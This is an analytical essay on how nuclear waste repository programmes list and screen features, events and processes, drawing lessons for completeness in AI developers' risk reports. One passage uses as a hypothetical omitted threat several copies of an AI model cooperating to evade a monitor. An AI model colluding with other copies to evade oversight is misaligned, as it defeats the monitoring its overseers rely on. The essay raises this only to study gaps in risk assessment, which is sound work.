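# Listing AI threats systematically: what nuclear waste repository safety assessment offers and where it fails

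## Repository safety assessment and the problem of what has been left out

Nuclear waste organisations use repository safety assessment to judge whether waste buried deep underground could harm people over the next 10,000 to a million years. Analysts list everything they can think of that might affect the waste, record why they keep or drop each entry, and base their calculations on what remains. Companies that develop advanced AI now publish assessments of how their systems might cause serious harm, and they too have trouble showing that nothing important is missing. Waste programmes have worked on this problem since the late 1970s.

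### Why nobody can test a repository

A deep geological repository is a network of tunnels and vaults, hundreds of metres underground, for permanently disposing of a country's most radioactive waste. Finland is closest to using one for spent reactor fuel. In October 2026 its government gave the company Posiva the world's first operating licence for such a facility, on the island of Olkiluoto (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, or about 3,300 canisters. Disposal has not begun, and the Finnish regulator, STUK, still has to inspect the plant. Posiva then expects to fill tunnels until the 2120s before closing them. The iron-and-copper canisters will lie 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock (Xinhua, *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository*,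 2026). STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years since 2000 supervising and assessing the project.

*Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018), a review that draws on 14 assessments from around the world, notes that 90% of the initial radioactive inventory of spent fuel decays within 100 years and 99.9% within 10,000. Some analyses still cover a million years because the remainder includes substances with half-lives of hundreds of thousands of years.

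Engineers can corrode a piece of copper in a laboratory or measure how water moves through the rock at the site, but they cannot watch the whole repository system age before they apply for a licence. Analysts have to check their computer models against data from other cases, as Tosoni and colleagues point out. The American licensing rule for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada, is published in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. It states that proof of how a repository will perform after closure "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word", so an applicant has to show a "reasonable expectation" of safety instead.

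The argument for safety therefore depends on a performance assessment, a calculation of how the closed repository may release radioactivity over time, including the uncertainties. Analysts build the assessment from a catalogue of features, events and processes, or FEPs. A feature is a part of the facility or its surroundings, such as a canister or an old borehole that nobody recorded. *Scenario Development in Safety Assessment*, a short account by Kuhlman, Bartol and other American and European waste specialists, describes events as discrete in time and processes as things that may be ongoing. An earthquake is an event, and the slow corrosion of a canister in groundwater is a process. A scenario is a set of possible futures that share the same important events, so that analysts can treat them together. In one scenario, people who have forgotten the repository drill through it into the aquifer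 below, and other people later pump water from that aquifer.

### Three questions about risk

The standard way of thinking about risk in this field comes from two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers form a table. Each row holds a scenario sᵢ, its probability pᵢ and its damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole table:

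R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because multiplication makes a rare catastrophe look the same as a frequent nuisance. They preferred to plot a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level.

Analysts can assign a likelihood and a severity only to scenarios they have listed. Suppose they overlook a scenario with a probability of 0.01 that would kill 1,000 people. Their curve is then too low by 0.01 at every level of damage up to 1,000 deaths. Better data on the listed scenarios will not correct the error, and may make the analysts more confident in the wrong curve.

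Kaplan and Garrick knew this objection well because critics had raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 American analysis of reactor accidents. The critic they paraphrase worries about the scenarios nobody thought of rather than the listed ones. Part of their answer was that every alternative to building reactors also has unlisted scenarios, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice. This is a fair point, but it is weaker when one option is much newer and less understood than the other.

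They also suggested adding a row called "other" for everything not yet imagined, and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. If an unlisted kind of accident happens at random φ times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). A thousand years of reactor operation without one is therefore strong evidence against a frequency of one per century, since the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 20,000. But it is almost no evidence against a frequency of one in 100,000 years, since the chance would then be 99%. For spent fuel, the first licensed repository has yet to receive a canister, so T is zero. The method also estimates only how often accidents happen, because nobody can say how bad an accident would be without some idea of what it is.

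Decades later, one of the two still saw this as the field's main weakness. *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, a conference address by Garrick (2018), names incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all others. Garrick attributed much of the incompleteness to choice. Analysts know how to do fuller assessments of nuclear plants but skip them because regulations do not require them. Stricter regulation could fix that, but it would not help with scenarios that no one has thought of.

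### The Sandia procedure

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory in New Mexico, worked out the procedure that waste programmes still follow in outline. Cranwell, Guzowski and colleagues (1982), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, wrote it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It has six steps:

1. Identify the events, features and processes that might matter.
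2. Classify them.
3. Screen them against stated criteria.
4. Combine the survivors into scenarios.
5. Screen the scenarios.
6. Select a final set for detailed calculation.

The list came from a panel of earth scientists who met in 1976–77, and the Sandia team compared it with other studies. It had 28 entries, from meteorites and glaciation to mining and the decay of shaft seals. The team sorted them by origin into natural, human-induced and repository-induced, and then by effect into those that let radioactivity out of the repository and those that change its path through the groundwater. An arrow in their flow chart leads from classification back to identification, because sorting a list can help people notice what is missing from it.

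They tried the procedure on an invented site, a valley with features typical of several American regions. The repository covers about 8 square kilometres at a depth of some 625 metres, in a bed of salt with water-bearing sandstone above and below it, and the groundwater drains to a river. Screening left eight phenomena. Four were ways out of the repository:

- a borehole or shaft into it;
- a borehole or shaft right through it to the lower aquifer;
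- a pair of openings that lets water flow down through the waste and up again;
- a large cavity dissolved in the salt.

The other four were wells in the upper aquifer, wells in the lower one, and two kinds of fault or intruded rock that block groundwater flow.

Each of the eight may be present or absent, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Cranwell and colleagues judged 16 of these meaningful, then cut them to 13 and finally to 12. The last cut shows the method working as intended. In their model, no radioactivity from the undisturbed site reached the river within 100,000 years. One of the blocking faults hardly changed the travel time, so they dropped the scenario in which that fault occurs alone.

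The cut from 16 scenarios to 13 is less tidy, because the document gives reasons for only two of the three removals. The third removed scenario, which combines the same fault with wells in the upper aquifer, is in the diagram of 16 but missing from the table of 13. The combination was worth considering, because the fault turns the flow upwards, towards the aquifer that those wells tap. A harsher version with a borehole added stayed in the final set and probably covers it, but readers have to work out that argument themselves, even though the document was meant to make such choices systematic.

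Ten of the final 12 scenarios involve a borehole, a shaft or a well, so in this demonstration people create most of the routes by which waste could escape, always by accident or for ordinary purposes. Cranwell and colleagues set aside sabotage after closure in a few lines, arguing that reaching the waste would take a massive drilling and excavation programme. That is reasonable for a repository in salt 600 metres down, but it means the method's founding example includes nobody who is trying to make the system fail.

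Reactor engineers already had tools for finding accident sequences. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from a failure and traces back the combinations of broken parts that could produce it. The Sandia team gave four reasons for not relying on these trees for a repository. Seals decay and salt dissolves over hundreds or thousands of years, which a yes-or-no branch describes badly. The processes feed back on one another, and trees do not represent such loops adequately. Many of these processes follow from ordinary physics once the conditions are given, so the analyst's main task is to find out which conditions hold. Finally, trees cut the system into artificial pieces, but the analyst needs to know how the whole system behaves. Kuhlman and colleagues add that the starting state of a body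 of rock is uncertain.

The break was only partial, because the Sandia diagram of combinations is still a yes-or-no tree. The team modeled the physics separately, in a groundwater simulation.

They wrote that most scenario probabilities would have to be subjective for lack of data, and they advised against multiplying these probabilities by consequences to estimate risk. They put the word "completeness" in quotation marks and claimed only that classification helps with it. According to the review *Scenario development for safety assessment in deep geologic disposal* (2024), the scenario development process has evolved somewhat since the 1980s, but its fundamental ideas remain unchanged.

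### Completeness and comprehensiveness

Tosoni and colleagues distinguish two standards that people often confuse. Completeness means covering every relevant factor and every scenario, while comprehensiveness requires covering only the factors or scenarios that matter to the conclusion about safety. The weaker standard exists because completeness is unachievable in practice. Even if each of Sandia's 28 entries could only be present or absent, there would be more than 268 million combinations.

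Scenarios are left out partly because computing power is limited. Given a fixed list of factors, each with a fixed number of possible states, a fast enough model could in principle run every combination. When it cannot, analysts need a rule for choosing which combinations to run, and the review found no accepted one. The review suggests covering all scenarios in which some part of the repository misses its performance target, for instance when the material packed around the canisters falls below a required density.

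No amount of computing helps with the list itself. Experts favour the factors they know best, misjudge the importance of others, simplify, and drop ideas to fit in with the group. Some factors are unknown to all of them. Tosoni and colleagues conclude that analysts can handle only what they can conceive of, and that nobody can check a list against reality to see whether it is complete or comprehensive.

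This makes comprehensiveness a more ambitious goal than it sounds. Analysts can know that an omitted factor does not matter only if someone has thought of it and checked. A claim of comprehensiveness is therefore well supported for the factors they considered and dropped, but for any others it depends on trust in how they searched. STUK once remarked that the scenario work for Olkiluoto might be partly lacking in comprehensiveness, but in 2026 it found no obstacle to the licence, so a regulator can evidently reach a decision without proof that the list is complete.

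### The same gap in AI risk reports

An AI threat model is an account of how an AI system, or someone using or attacking it, could cause a given harm. For example, it might set out the steps by which a criminal with modest skills could use a coding agent to break into a hospital's network. Some writers use the term more narrowly. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the organisation SaferAI, describe threat modelling as one part of risk modelling, usually involving an adversary who intends harm. The wider sense also includes systems that cause harm unintentionally.

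Touzet and colleagues apply Kaplan and Garrick's three questions to AI and find that the answers in published work are uneven. Public risk scenarios tend to cover one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and seldom trace the whole path from the source of danger to the harm. Published estimates mostly measure what a model can do, which is an input to a risk calculation rather than its result. AI developers have one advantage over Posiva, because they can run their system as often as they like before releasing it. But Touzet and colleagues warn that laboratory tests are unlikely to give certainty about how a system will behave elsewhere.

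A reader of a developer's risk report can dispute its estimates and ask for better tests, but it is harder to judge what the report leaves out. Suppose the report covers cyberattacks and biological weapons but not several copies of a model cooperating to evade a monitor. The developer may have examined that threat and dismissed it for good reasons, run out of time, or never thought of it, and the reader can't tell which from the report. If the developer also published a list of the threats it considered, with the reason for each decision, an outsider could look this one up and dispute the reason given or, if the threat wasn't listed, report the gap.

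Waste programmes produce such a record as part of a longer process. Analysts compile a list that may run to hundreds of FEPs, usually with the help of a master list such as that of the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency. They screen the entries and record their reasons. From the entries they keep, they build a base scenario, in which the repository behaves as designed, and alternatives in which something goes wrong. Nobody can predict the behaviour of future people who might drill into the site, so regulators or conventions set the assumptions about it. Modellers calculate the releases for each scenario, and regulators and outside critics then examine the results and the record. According to Kuhlman and colleagues, the order is loose in practice, because a modelling result can overturn a screening decision and a change in the repository's design can send the analysts back to the beginning.

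## How catalogues of features, events and processes are compiled

A waste organisation that needs a FEP catalogue can ask a group of experts what might happen, copy from other programmes' catalogues, or start from broad categories and divide them until the entries are specific enough to use. A working group of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) tried versions of all three in the 1990s. According to the NEA's *Features, Events and Processes (FEPs) for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2000), brainstorming alone is slow and tends to produce an incomplete or uneven list. Copying is more objective, but the compilers need a good scheme for sorting what they collect and must still add whatever the earlier lists lacked. Dividing categories addresses completeness most directly, but it is hard to begin, and different people would choose different categories. Most programmes have mixed the methods,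 and because they publish their lists, a new catalogue usually starts from an existing one.

### A workshop in Sweden

In the late 1980s Sweden's nuclear regulator, SKI, and the company responsible for the country's spent fuel, SKB, jointly drew up a list of features, events and processes for a hypothetical repository with copper canisters in typical Swedish bedrock. They did this well before any licence application. *The joint SKI/SKB scenario development project* (Andersson, Carlsson and colleagues, 1989) describes how the work began at a workshop in September 1988. The organisers formed four groups of five people and gave each group about four hours. Each group sorted its ideas differently: by probability, by location, by time period, or by origin (natural, human or caused by the repository).

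Each group of five specialists, working for an afternoon, came up with events or processes that the other three groups had missed. The group that sorted by origin produced the longest list. The group that sorted by time found its scheme useful only for drawing attention to the very early years. Andersson and colleagues could not tell whether the lists differed because of the schemes, the people or the short time. No two groups used the same scheme, so the results could not settle the question.

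The organisers merged the four lists and kept everything, including duplicates, because they could remove unsuitable entries later. This was a sensible way to stop consensus from removing ideas that only one group had, but it could not recover ideas that a group had talked one of its own members out of. The organisers later invited participants to propose more entries, but the list grew by only ten, to about 150. Perhaps little was missing, or perhaps people stop looking once they have a long list in front of them. Andersson and colleagues called the list extensive but not complete, and thought that review by broad groups in society was probably the best way to make it reasonably complete.

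The Swedish team wrote a short memo on each entry because a bare heading is hard to review. Ideally, each memo gave a definition, causes, effects, a way to model the entry, references, and the reason for dropping the entry or grouping it with others. According to NEA, this exercise introduced the term FEP. The team tried to record every factor that might matter, whereas earlier lists had mostly covered phenomena that could set off a scenario.

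### Nine lists become one

SKI's next project, SITE-94, was a trial assessment of an imaginary repository at a real site. The consultancy Kemakta was developing the project's FEP list, and Stenhouse, Chapman and Sumerling, three consultants at another firm, prepared a second list to check it against. *SITE-94 Scenario Development FEP Audit List Preparation* (1993) pooled nine published lists, including the joint Swedish list of 1989, from five countries and two international agencies. The Canadian list had 275 entries and the one from Sandia only 29. Together the nine lists had over 1,200 entries, among which "duplications abound".

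The compilers sorted the entries into eight categories, such as container, far field (the rock further from the waste) and human actions, and admitted that the division was relatively arbitrary. They then set aside entries that did not fit a Swedish repository, including those on salt deposits and vitrified waste, and some they found too vague, philosophical or incomprehensible. They marked meteorites, war and sabotage for separate treatment. They deleted nothing, and listed every entry they had set aside in an appendix with a code for the reason. They grouped the rest under some 10 to 15 headings per category, which they considered few enough to manage without losing the character of the individual entries.

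The check took place in Stockholm on 21 April 1993. Two of the compilers and two Kemakta specialists went through the lists entry by entry, ticked what Kemakta already had, and noted a cause and an effect for anything it needed to add. To keep the check independent, Stenhouse and colleagues had excluded from their sources a list that Kemakta had helped produce for a different Swedish repository.

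### How WIPP went from 900 entries to 240

The US Department of Energy (DOE) used the appendix of rejected entries when it sought approval for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository for defence waste 655 metres down in a bed of salt in New Mexico. Galson, Swift and colleagues explain in *Scenario Development for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Compliance Certification Application* that DOE began with the same nine lists because the Swedish compilation was the best documented and most comprehensive checklist available. But the Swedes had filtered it for a repository in granite with copper canisters, so DOE put the rejected entries back. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to rule on the application, noted this in its review, *CARD No. 54 Scope of Compliance Assessments*. After removing duplicates, DOE had about 900 entries for a draft application in 1995.

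To find what the nine lists lacked, DOE searched its own project documents and consulted staff, the EPA and outside groups, including the New Mexico Attorney General's office and several citizens' organisations. The list in the final application of October 1996 had 236 entries. According to Galson and colleagues, DOE gave each process a single entry even if it acted in several parts of the repository. It dropped entries on high-level waste and other things that WIPP would not contain, merged detailed entries about the surface environment into a few general ones, and left out chemical hazards that the radiation standard did not cover. It made a few entries more detailed, for instance splitting "dissolution" into deep, lateral and shallow dissolution because these are distinct processes at WIPP.

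The application included a table linking the 900 draft entries to the final 236, so a reader could look up what happened to each one. The EPA considered DOE's early identification and screening thorough but not sufficiently documented. It accepted the documentation of the later reduction from 900 to 236.

DOE also removed the entries on errors in constructing, operating and decommissioning the facility, on the grounds that its administrative and quality control procedures would ensure that this work was done properly. Neither document gives this removal enough attention. It happened during consolidation, before DOE applied its three formal screening grounds of regulation, probability and consequence, so nobody had to argue that such errors were improbable or harmless. DOE's reasoning is also nearly circular, because quality control can itself fail. A release of radioactivity at WIPP in 2014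 later cast doubt on the assumption that the procedures would prevent such errors.

Compilers differ in how they treat accidents. The NEA's international list has entries for "Quality control" and "Accidents and unplanned events". SKB, in an assessment that began in the early 2000s, excluded severe mishaps and sabotage but kept what it considered reasonable mishaps, such as workers packing clay badly around a canister. Skagius (2004), in *Interim FEP report for the safety assessment SR-Can*, gives two reasons for the exclusion. Severe events are improbable, and if one did happen, SKB would know about it before sealing the repository and could assess the actual damage. The second reason is fair for a dropped canister but much weaker for sabotage, since a saboteur would try to hide the damage.

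A study of the Nevada Test Site shows a simpler reduction. The site had 13 boreholes, each about 37 metres deep, and some held defence waste. An earlier attempt to identify scenarios there had followed no defined method, and reviewers would have struggled to reproduce it. Guzowski and Newman (1993), in *Preliminary Identification of Potentially Disruptive Scenarios at the Greater Confinement Disposal Facility*, started again with 761 entries from 11 references and reduced them to 205 (27%), mainly by removing duplicates and repetitions under slightly different names. DOE kept a similar share at WIPP (26%) but lost some subjects as well as repetition, which a reader could not tell from the totals alone.

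### The NEA database and the master list

By 1993 several countries had their own lists, and the NEA set up a working group to bring them together. The resulting database contains an international list of general entries, each with a short definition, and a collection of lists from particular projects. Each project entry is linked to one or more entries on the international list, so a reader can look up the general entry for gas from corroding metal, for example, and see how each project dealt with it.

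The group built the master list from a 1992 NEA example list, which they re-sorted under a new scheme, merging entries that overlapped. They then tried to link the entries in existing project lists to it, and any that didn't fit under a master entry revealed an omission. The first public version had 134 entries. The group had aimed for about 100 and certainly no more than 200, because very general entries don't prompt ideas, while very detailed ones steer the analyst and make the list harder to complete. "Container materials and characteristics" was about right, since nearly every repository has containers of some kind, whereas an entry for copper canisters belonged in a project list.

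Linking entries, known as mapping, also needs rules. With enough ingenuity one can connect almost anything in a repository to almost anything else, which would make the index useless. The NEA therefore asked for at least one link per project entry, preferably no more than two, and told people to base links on an entry's description instead of its title.

The first release in 2000 contained eight project lists, and an update in 2006 raised that to 11. The current international list is version 3.1, a minor update that NEA issued in 2024 after reviewing lists from recent safety cases. Anyone can browse it online without an account. The 2000 report recommends the international list as a prompt for discussion and a check on finished assessments, and NEA has never presented it as proof of completeness.

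In SKB's 2004 check, Skagius compared SKB's existing descriptions of repository processes with all 1,418 entries in the eight project lists. One person did the mapping, under written rules that kept expert judgement to a minimum, and a group of three settled the difficult cases. Each entry was linked to something SKB already covered, marked as requiring a change to SKB's description, set aside for later, or judged irrelevant.

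The irrelevant entries numbered 312, or 22%, and the database records a reason for each. There were only three acceptable reasons:

- The entry did not suit SKB's waste, design or geology.
- It was a heading with no description, and other entries appeared to cover it.
- It was very general, and more specific entries covered it.

Entries stayed in when there was doubt. For example, some entries about concrete barriers in repositories for less radioactive waste were kept because SKB's design also contains some concrete. Of the relevant entries, 520 concerned processes inside the repository system, 256 the surface environment, 184 outside influences such as climate, 160 the initial state of the system, and 113 methods. Together with the 312, these add up to more than 1,418 because an entry could belong to several groups.

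The check led SKB to add entries to its list for microbes, structural changes in the fuel and electric currents in the ground, all subject to review by specialists. It added none for the canister itself. The check lets outsiders dispute the decision made on each entry in the eight lists, but it cannot reveal a factor that all eight projects missed.

### Yucca Mountain

*The Development of the Yucca Mountain Project Feature, Event, and Process (FEP)*, by Freeze, Swift and Brodsky, gives an unusually clear account of where the catalogue's 1,646 entries came from. The first 1,261 came from a draft of the NEA database. A search of the project's own literature added 292, technical workshops added 82, writing the screening reports added nine, and an audit for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added two. Many of the 292 were added because Yucca Mountain was the only proposed repository in fractured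 volcanic rock above the water table, so the other programmes had had no reason to consider such rock.

Freeze and colleagues picked out 323 of the 1,646 entries as primary and attached the rest to these, rather than writing a screening argument for every entry. Each primary entry was wide enough to cover closely related matters and narrow enough for a single decision. Often an attached entry was just another country's name for the same thing. A later version had 328 primary entries, and the licence application had 374, according to DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report for the site.

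For the application, DOE also changed the classification. Events and processes act on features, so DOE classified each entry by feature and by type of process, such as chemical or mechanical, or type of event, such as an earthquake or volcanic activity. The features are listed roughly in the order in which water would reach the waste and then carry radioactivity away, from the surface soil down through the waste package to the groundwater below. An analyst can go along the row for one feature and ask whether each type of process could affect it. A more recent catalogue for salt repositories, which NEA describes on its website, uses the same approach with a full grid. Analysts will notice an empty cell, though it may be empty for good reason.

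### Lists with common ancestors

The catalogues look better tested than they are because so many of them agree. Suppose a compiler has a one in ten chance of overlooking some factor. Two compilers who work independently will both overlook it only one time in a hundred. If the second copies from the first and adds nothing, the chance stays at one in ten, however many others do the same.

NEA gives enough history to trace some of the copying. It based its 1992 example list on work for the British waste company Nirex. Belgian and Dutch teams built their lists on the example list, and the NEA group used it as the starting point for the international list. When Stenhouse and colleagues counted Nirex and NEA as two of their nine sources, they probably counted much of the same thinking twice. The Nevada study has a similar problem, because its 11 references include two earlier American lists and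 a list from the International Atomic Energy Agency that resembles them, whose origin the agency did not state.

SKB's 2004 check was less independent than one might assume from the figure of 1,418. One of the eight project lists was the 1989 joint list, which SKB had helped to write. Versions of three others had gone into the 1993 Swedish compilation, and two more, those for SITE-94 and WIPP, drew on that compilation. That leaves two lists without any of these connections.

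The same people also worked on several of these lists. Chapman and Sumerling, who helped to compile the 1993 list, had each co-written one of its nine sources. Skagius took part in the Stockholm meeting as one of the Kemakta specialists, and 11 years later carried out the mapping for SKB. This is not improper, since few people have the necessary expertise and a newcomer would do the job worse. But a factor that this small community finds hard to imagine could be missing from every list.

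DOE took the problem more seriously than most. For the licence application, it commissioned an alternate list that did not start from any catalogue. The analysts wrote down what the repository has to do, divided each function into smaller ones until they matched the main list's level of detail, and compared the two lists. This kept them from copying omissions from existing catalogues, though as members of the same profession they could still have overlooked the same things.

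### What the totals mean

It is tempting to compare catalogues by length, and the table gives the figures for doing so.

| Catalogue | Entries collected | Entries in the resulting list |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Swedish exercise, 1989 | four workshop lists | about 150 |
| Nevada Test Site, 1993 | 761 | 205 |
| WIPP application, 1996 | about 900 in the draft | 236 |
| Yucca Mountain, before the licence application | 1,646 | 323, later 328 |
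| Yucca Mountain licence application | 328 from the previous stage | 374 |

The comparison is of little use because the compilers defined some entries more broadly than others. The WIPP list had one entry for a process wherever it acted. The Yucca Mountain list has separate entries for general corrosion of the waste packages, the metal shields above them and the cladding around the fuel. An earlier entry on excavation and construction became two, one for chemical effects and one for mechanical effects. DOE acknowledges that part of the growth from 328 entries came from this kind of reorganisation, which added no technical content.

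Sources disagree on the length of even a short list. The Sandia catalogue has 28 entries by the count in the previous section, 29 according to Stenhouse and colleagues, and 30 according to NEA. A regulator who required a minimum number of entries would learn very little from seeing it met. The breadth of entries also matters, because a narrow entry is easier to dismiss as unimportant than the broad one it came from.

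### The case for relying on the lists anyway

Defenders of the catalogues can reply that these faults have caused little damage over decades of use. Since the 1980s, specialists from many countries have used the lists, compared them and added to them, while regulators and opponents have looked for gaps. When the NEA database gained new project lists in 2006, DOE reviewed them and found nothing outside the scope of what it already had. The NEA's own review of recent lists led to only a minor update in 2024. If a major physical process were missing, all these people would have had to overlook it.

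This is a convincing argument that the lists have no gross omissions, at least for the kinds of repository that people have studied for a long time. It is less convincing for subjects that the whole field has agreed to leave to someone else. DOE listed construction errors at WIPP in its draft and then deliberately took them out, so longer experience with the lists would not have put them back.

The reply is also weaker for anything new. The international database was already the most complete collection of its kind when work began on the Yucca Mountain list. But 385 of the list's 1,646 entries, nearly a quarter, had to come from the project's own literature, its workshops and reports, and an outside audit.

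## How entries are screened out

A finished catalogue contains many entries that hardly affect a repository, and a model that included them all would be slow to run and hard to understand. Analysts therefore decide, entry by entry, what to keep in the performance assessment. American rules require them to give a written reason for each entry they leave out. At WIPP the reasons filled an appendix of several hundred pages, according to Galson and colleagues.

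Analysts can drop an entry if a regulation excludes it, if it is too improbable, or if it would change the results too little. *Feature, Event, and Process Screening and Scenario Development for The Yucca Mountain* (Swift, Barr and colleagues, 1999) explains that the project's analysts checked the regulations first, then tested either probability or consequence, starting with whichever was easier. For example, they did not have to model the effects of a huge meteorite impact if they could show that it was improbable enough.

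### The three grounds in use

DOE dropped the entry "Social and institutional developments" at Yucca Mountain because of a regulation. Society will change over 10,000 years, and the changes could affect how much radiation people receive. But the licensing rules fix the main characteristics of the surroundings and of the person whose dose the analysts calculate, so DOE did not have to guess how people would live in the future. Other rules limit which human actions the assessment considers.

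At WIPP, DOE preferred to screen out entries on regulatory grounds whenever more than one ground applied. That saved work, but the record doesn't show whether those entries were also improbable or harmless. If the regulator changed the rule, someone would have to make that argument from scratch.

DOE screened out nuclear criticality at Yucca Mountain, a self-sustaining chain reaction that would produce heat and more radioactive material, because it was too improbable. DOE designed the canisters to prevent a chain reaction even if they flooded in their original state. One could therefore start inside a package only after a breach, the entry of water, and some change in the contents, such as loss of the neutron-absorbing material. DOE set the probability of many of the necessary steps to 1, which can only raise the estimate, and the total was still below the regulatory limit.

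One example of an entry screened out for low consequence is the heat from decaying waste at WIPP. Galson and colleagues report that DOE showed this heat would not significantly stress the rock, alter its chemistry or set fluids moving. DOE also found no significant effect from the heat that the concrete seals and magnesium oxide backfill release when they take up water.

The American rules give a numerical threshold for "improbable" but not for "significant". Analysts often avoid rerunning the whole assessment by showing that an entry has no effect on an intermediate result, such as the concentration of radioactive substances in water leaving the repository. They might also be tempted to call almost anything insignificant when the safety margin is large. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would license Yucca Mountain, resisted this in an early guide for reviewers. They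 wanted to know about anything that could significantly change the margin below the dose limit, even if the calculated doses were very small.

Sometimes an entry is screened out on the promise that the site will be well managed. At WIPP, DOE had removed errors in construction and operation before formal screening began. At Yucca Mountain, DOE kept an entry for inadequate quality control on the list and screened it out, arguing that administrative and procedural controls would keep operations within the conditions it had analysed. The argument is no stronger than it was at WIPP, but a critic can find it and dispute it. DOE did not rely entirely on the promise, since its calculations still included the early failure of waste packages with manufacturing or handling defects.

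### Entries that help, and entries inside other entries

The Department of Energy (DOE) dropped some WIPP entries because they would only make the repository safer. Dropping them simplified the analysis when DOE was unsure how to model a benefit or when modelling it would have been unreasonably difficult. Leaving out a benefit makes the estimated releases too high, which doesn't hurt an applicant whose estimates still meet the limit. DOE's *Appendix SCR-2019 Feature, Event, and Process Screening for PA* (2019), the screening record for a later renewal of WIPP's certification, moves two entries into this group that DOE had previously dropped as insignificant. They are the effect of density differences on groundwater flow and the chemical changes that boreholes cause in some of the rock layers.

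Analysts can ignore an insignificant effect whether it helps or harms, but they can ignore an effect as beneficial only if they are right that it helps. As Galson and colleagues describe the practice, the benefit may be to just one part of the system, so the effect could still harm another part. A tighter seal, for example, might keep water out but also trap gas until its pressure damaged the rock.

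In other cases DOE argued that its treatment of one entry already covered another. Suppose a model lets the permeability of a rock layer vary by a factor of 100 because the measurements disagree. If a minor process could double the permeability, an analyst can argue that the range already allows for it. DOE regarded such entries as implicitly included, not dropped. The argument is reasonable for one process but gets weaker each time it is reused. Seven such processes acting together could raise the permeability by a factor of 128, more than the whole range.

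### One chance in 10,000

At both WIPP and Yucca Mountain, analysts may leave out anything with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening within 10,000 years of disposal, or about one in 100 million per year. When the probability is uncertain, DOE makes the cautious choice of comparing the mean of the range with the limit. For example, if nine out of ten equally credible estimates put the 10,000-year probability of an event at one in a million and the tenth puts it at one in 500, the mean is about two in 10,000. The event stays in, even though nine of the estimates are one-hundredth of the limit.

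The longer the assessment period, the more likely it is that an event below the limit will happen. The Yucca Mountain assessment runs far beyond 10,000 years, but entries that DOE excluded for the first 10,000 years stay excluded for the rest. An event with a probability of just under one in 100 million per year has almost a 1% chance of happening in a million years. The rules do require DOE to consider earthquakes, volcanic activity, climate change and corrosion in the later period, but DOE had already included all four.

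Galson and colleagues acknowledge that for most of the entries dropped as improbable at WIPP, DOE could not estimate a meaningful probability to compare with the limit and made a qualitative argument instead. For some, such as an explosion from a nuclear chain reaction, it argued that nobody had identified a mechanism that could cause them in the repository. For natural events that had left no trace in the Delaware Basin, the region around WIPP, it assumed a probability of zero.

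DOE could have produced numbers for these natural events by counting them over a much larger area. Galson and colleagues objected that such numbers would leave out what geologists know about the differences between regions. The objection is a good one, since volcanoes hundreds of kilometres away are a poor guide to a basin that has none. But a quiet past cannot by itself show that an event's rate is below the limit. By the formula used earlier for unlisted accidents, e^(−φT), an event that happens on average once in 100 million years has a 5% chance of not happening in about 300 million years. The salt at WIPP is roughly 250 million years old, so even a record with no such events since it formed would not quite be long enough. DOE's case therefore depends on geologists' understanding of why the basin is quiet.

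When an entry is screened out because it has no known mechanism, the strength of that argument depends on how hard people have looked for one. Similarly, when a developer drops an AI threat because its models lack some ability, the strength of its reasoning depends on how well it tested for that ability.

At Yucca Mountain, DOE treated some of these cases differently. When it considered an event extremely improbable but could not support a figure, it judged the consequences qualitatively, taking into account that it did not expect the event to happen. If likelihood and consequences together seemed insignificant, it dropped the entry for low consequence. DOE defends this by pointing out that the rules define a performance assessment as weighting doses by their probability. That is a fair reading of the rules, but a reader who sees "low consequence" will probably assume that the event would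 do little harm, when part of the reason for dropping it is that DOE does not expect it to happen.

### The "unlikely" class of 2002

Yucca Mountain has a second, higher probability limit for excluding events from two calculations. Besides the main assessment of the dose to an individual, DOE must calculate what would happen if someone drilled through a waste package, and whether groundwater would stay clean enough. The EPA wanted these two calculations to focus on how the repository would probably behave, so its standards exclude "unlikely" events as well as "very unlikely" ones, whose probability is below one in 10,000. The EPA left the NRC to define "unlikely".

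The NRC defined an unlikely event in the Federal Register (2002), the US government's official journal of regulations, as one with less than a 10% chance but at least a 0.01% chance of happening in 10,000 years. That is an annual probability below one in 100,000 but no lower than one in 100 million. The NRC added that the definition was meant for these particular very long-term calculations and set no precedent for other uses of the word "unlikely".

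Five organisations commented on the proposal. The DOE and two industry bodies supported it. The EPA wanted to lower the top of the range to one in a million per year, so that the two calculations would leave out fewer events. Its best argument was that estimates for rare events are very uncertain, so a lower figure would give more confidence that no likely event had been left out. Little would be lost, because analysts could still drop anything with no significant effect. The NRC replied that an event with a 1% chance in 10,000 years is neither expected nor likely, and that analysts should study the uncertainty instead of compensating for it with a stricter limit. It also reminded the EPA of its own warning that too much caution can bias an analysis and distract from the important questions. The same warning applies to leaving out beneficial entries.

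Nevada objected that the new class would remove volcanic activity from both calculations, even though it could contribute the most to the dose. According to the Federal Register, the NRC answered that the EPA's standards classify events by likelihood, not risk. It also argued that an eruption would expose people mainly through the air, whereas these two calculations are about water. The main assessment would still include volcanic activity.

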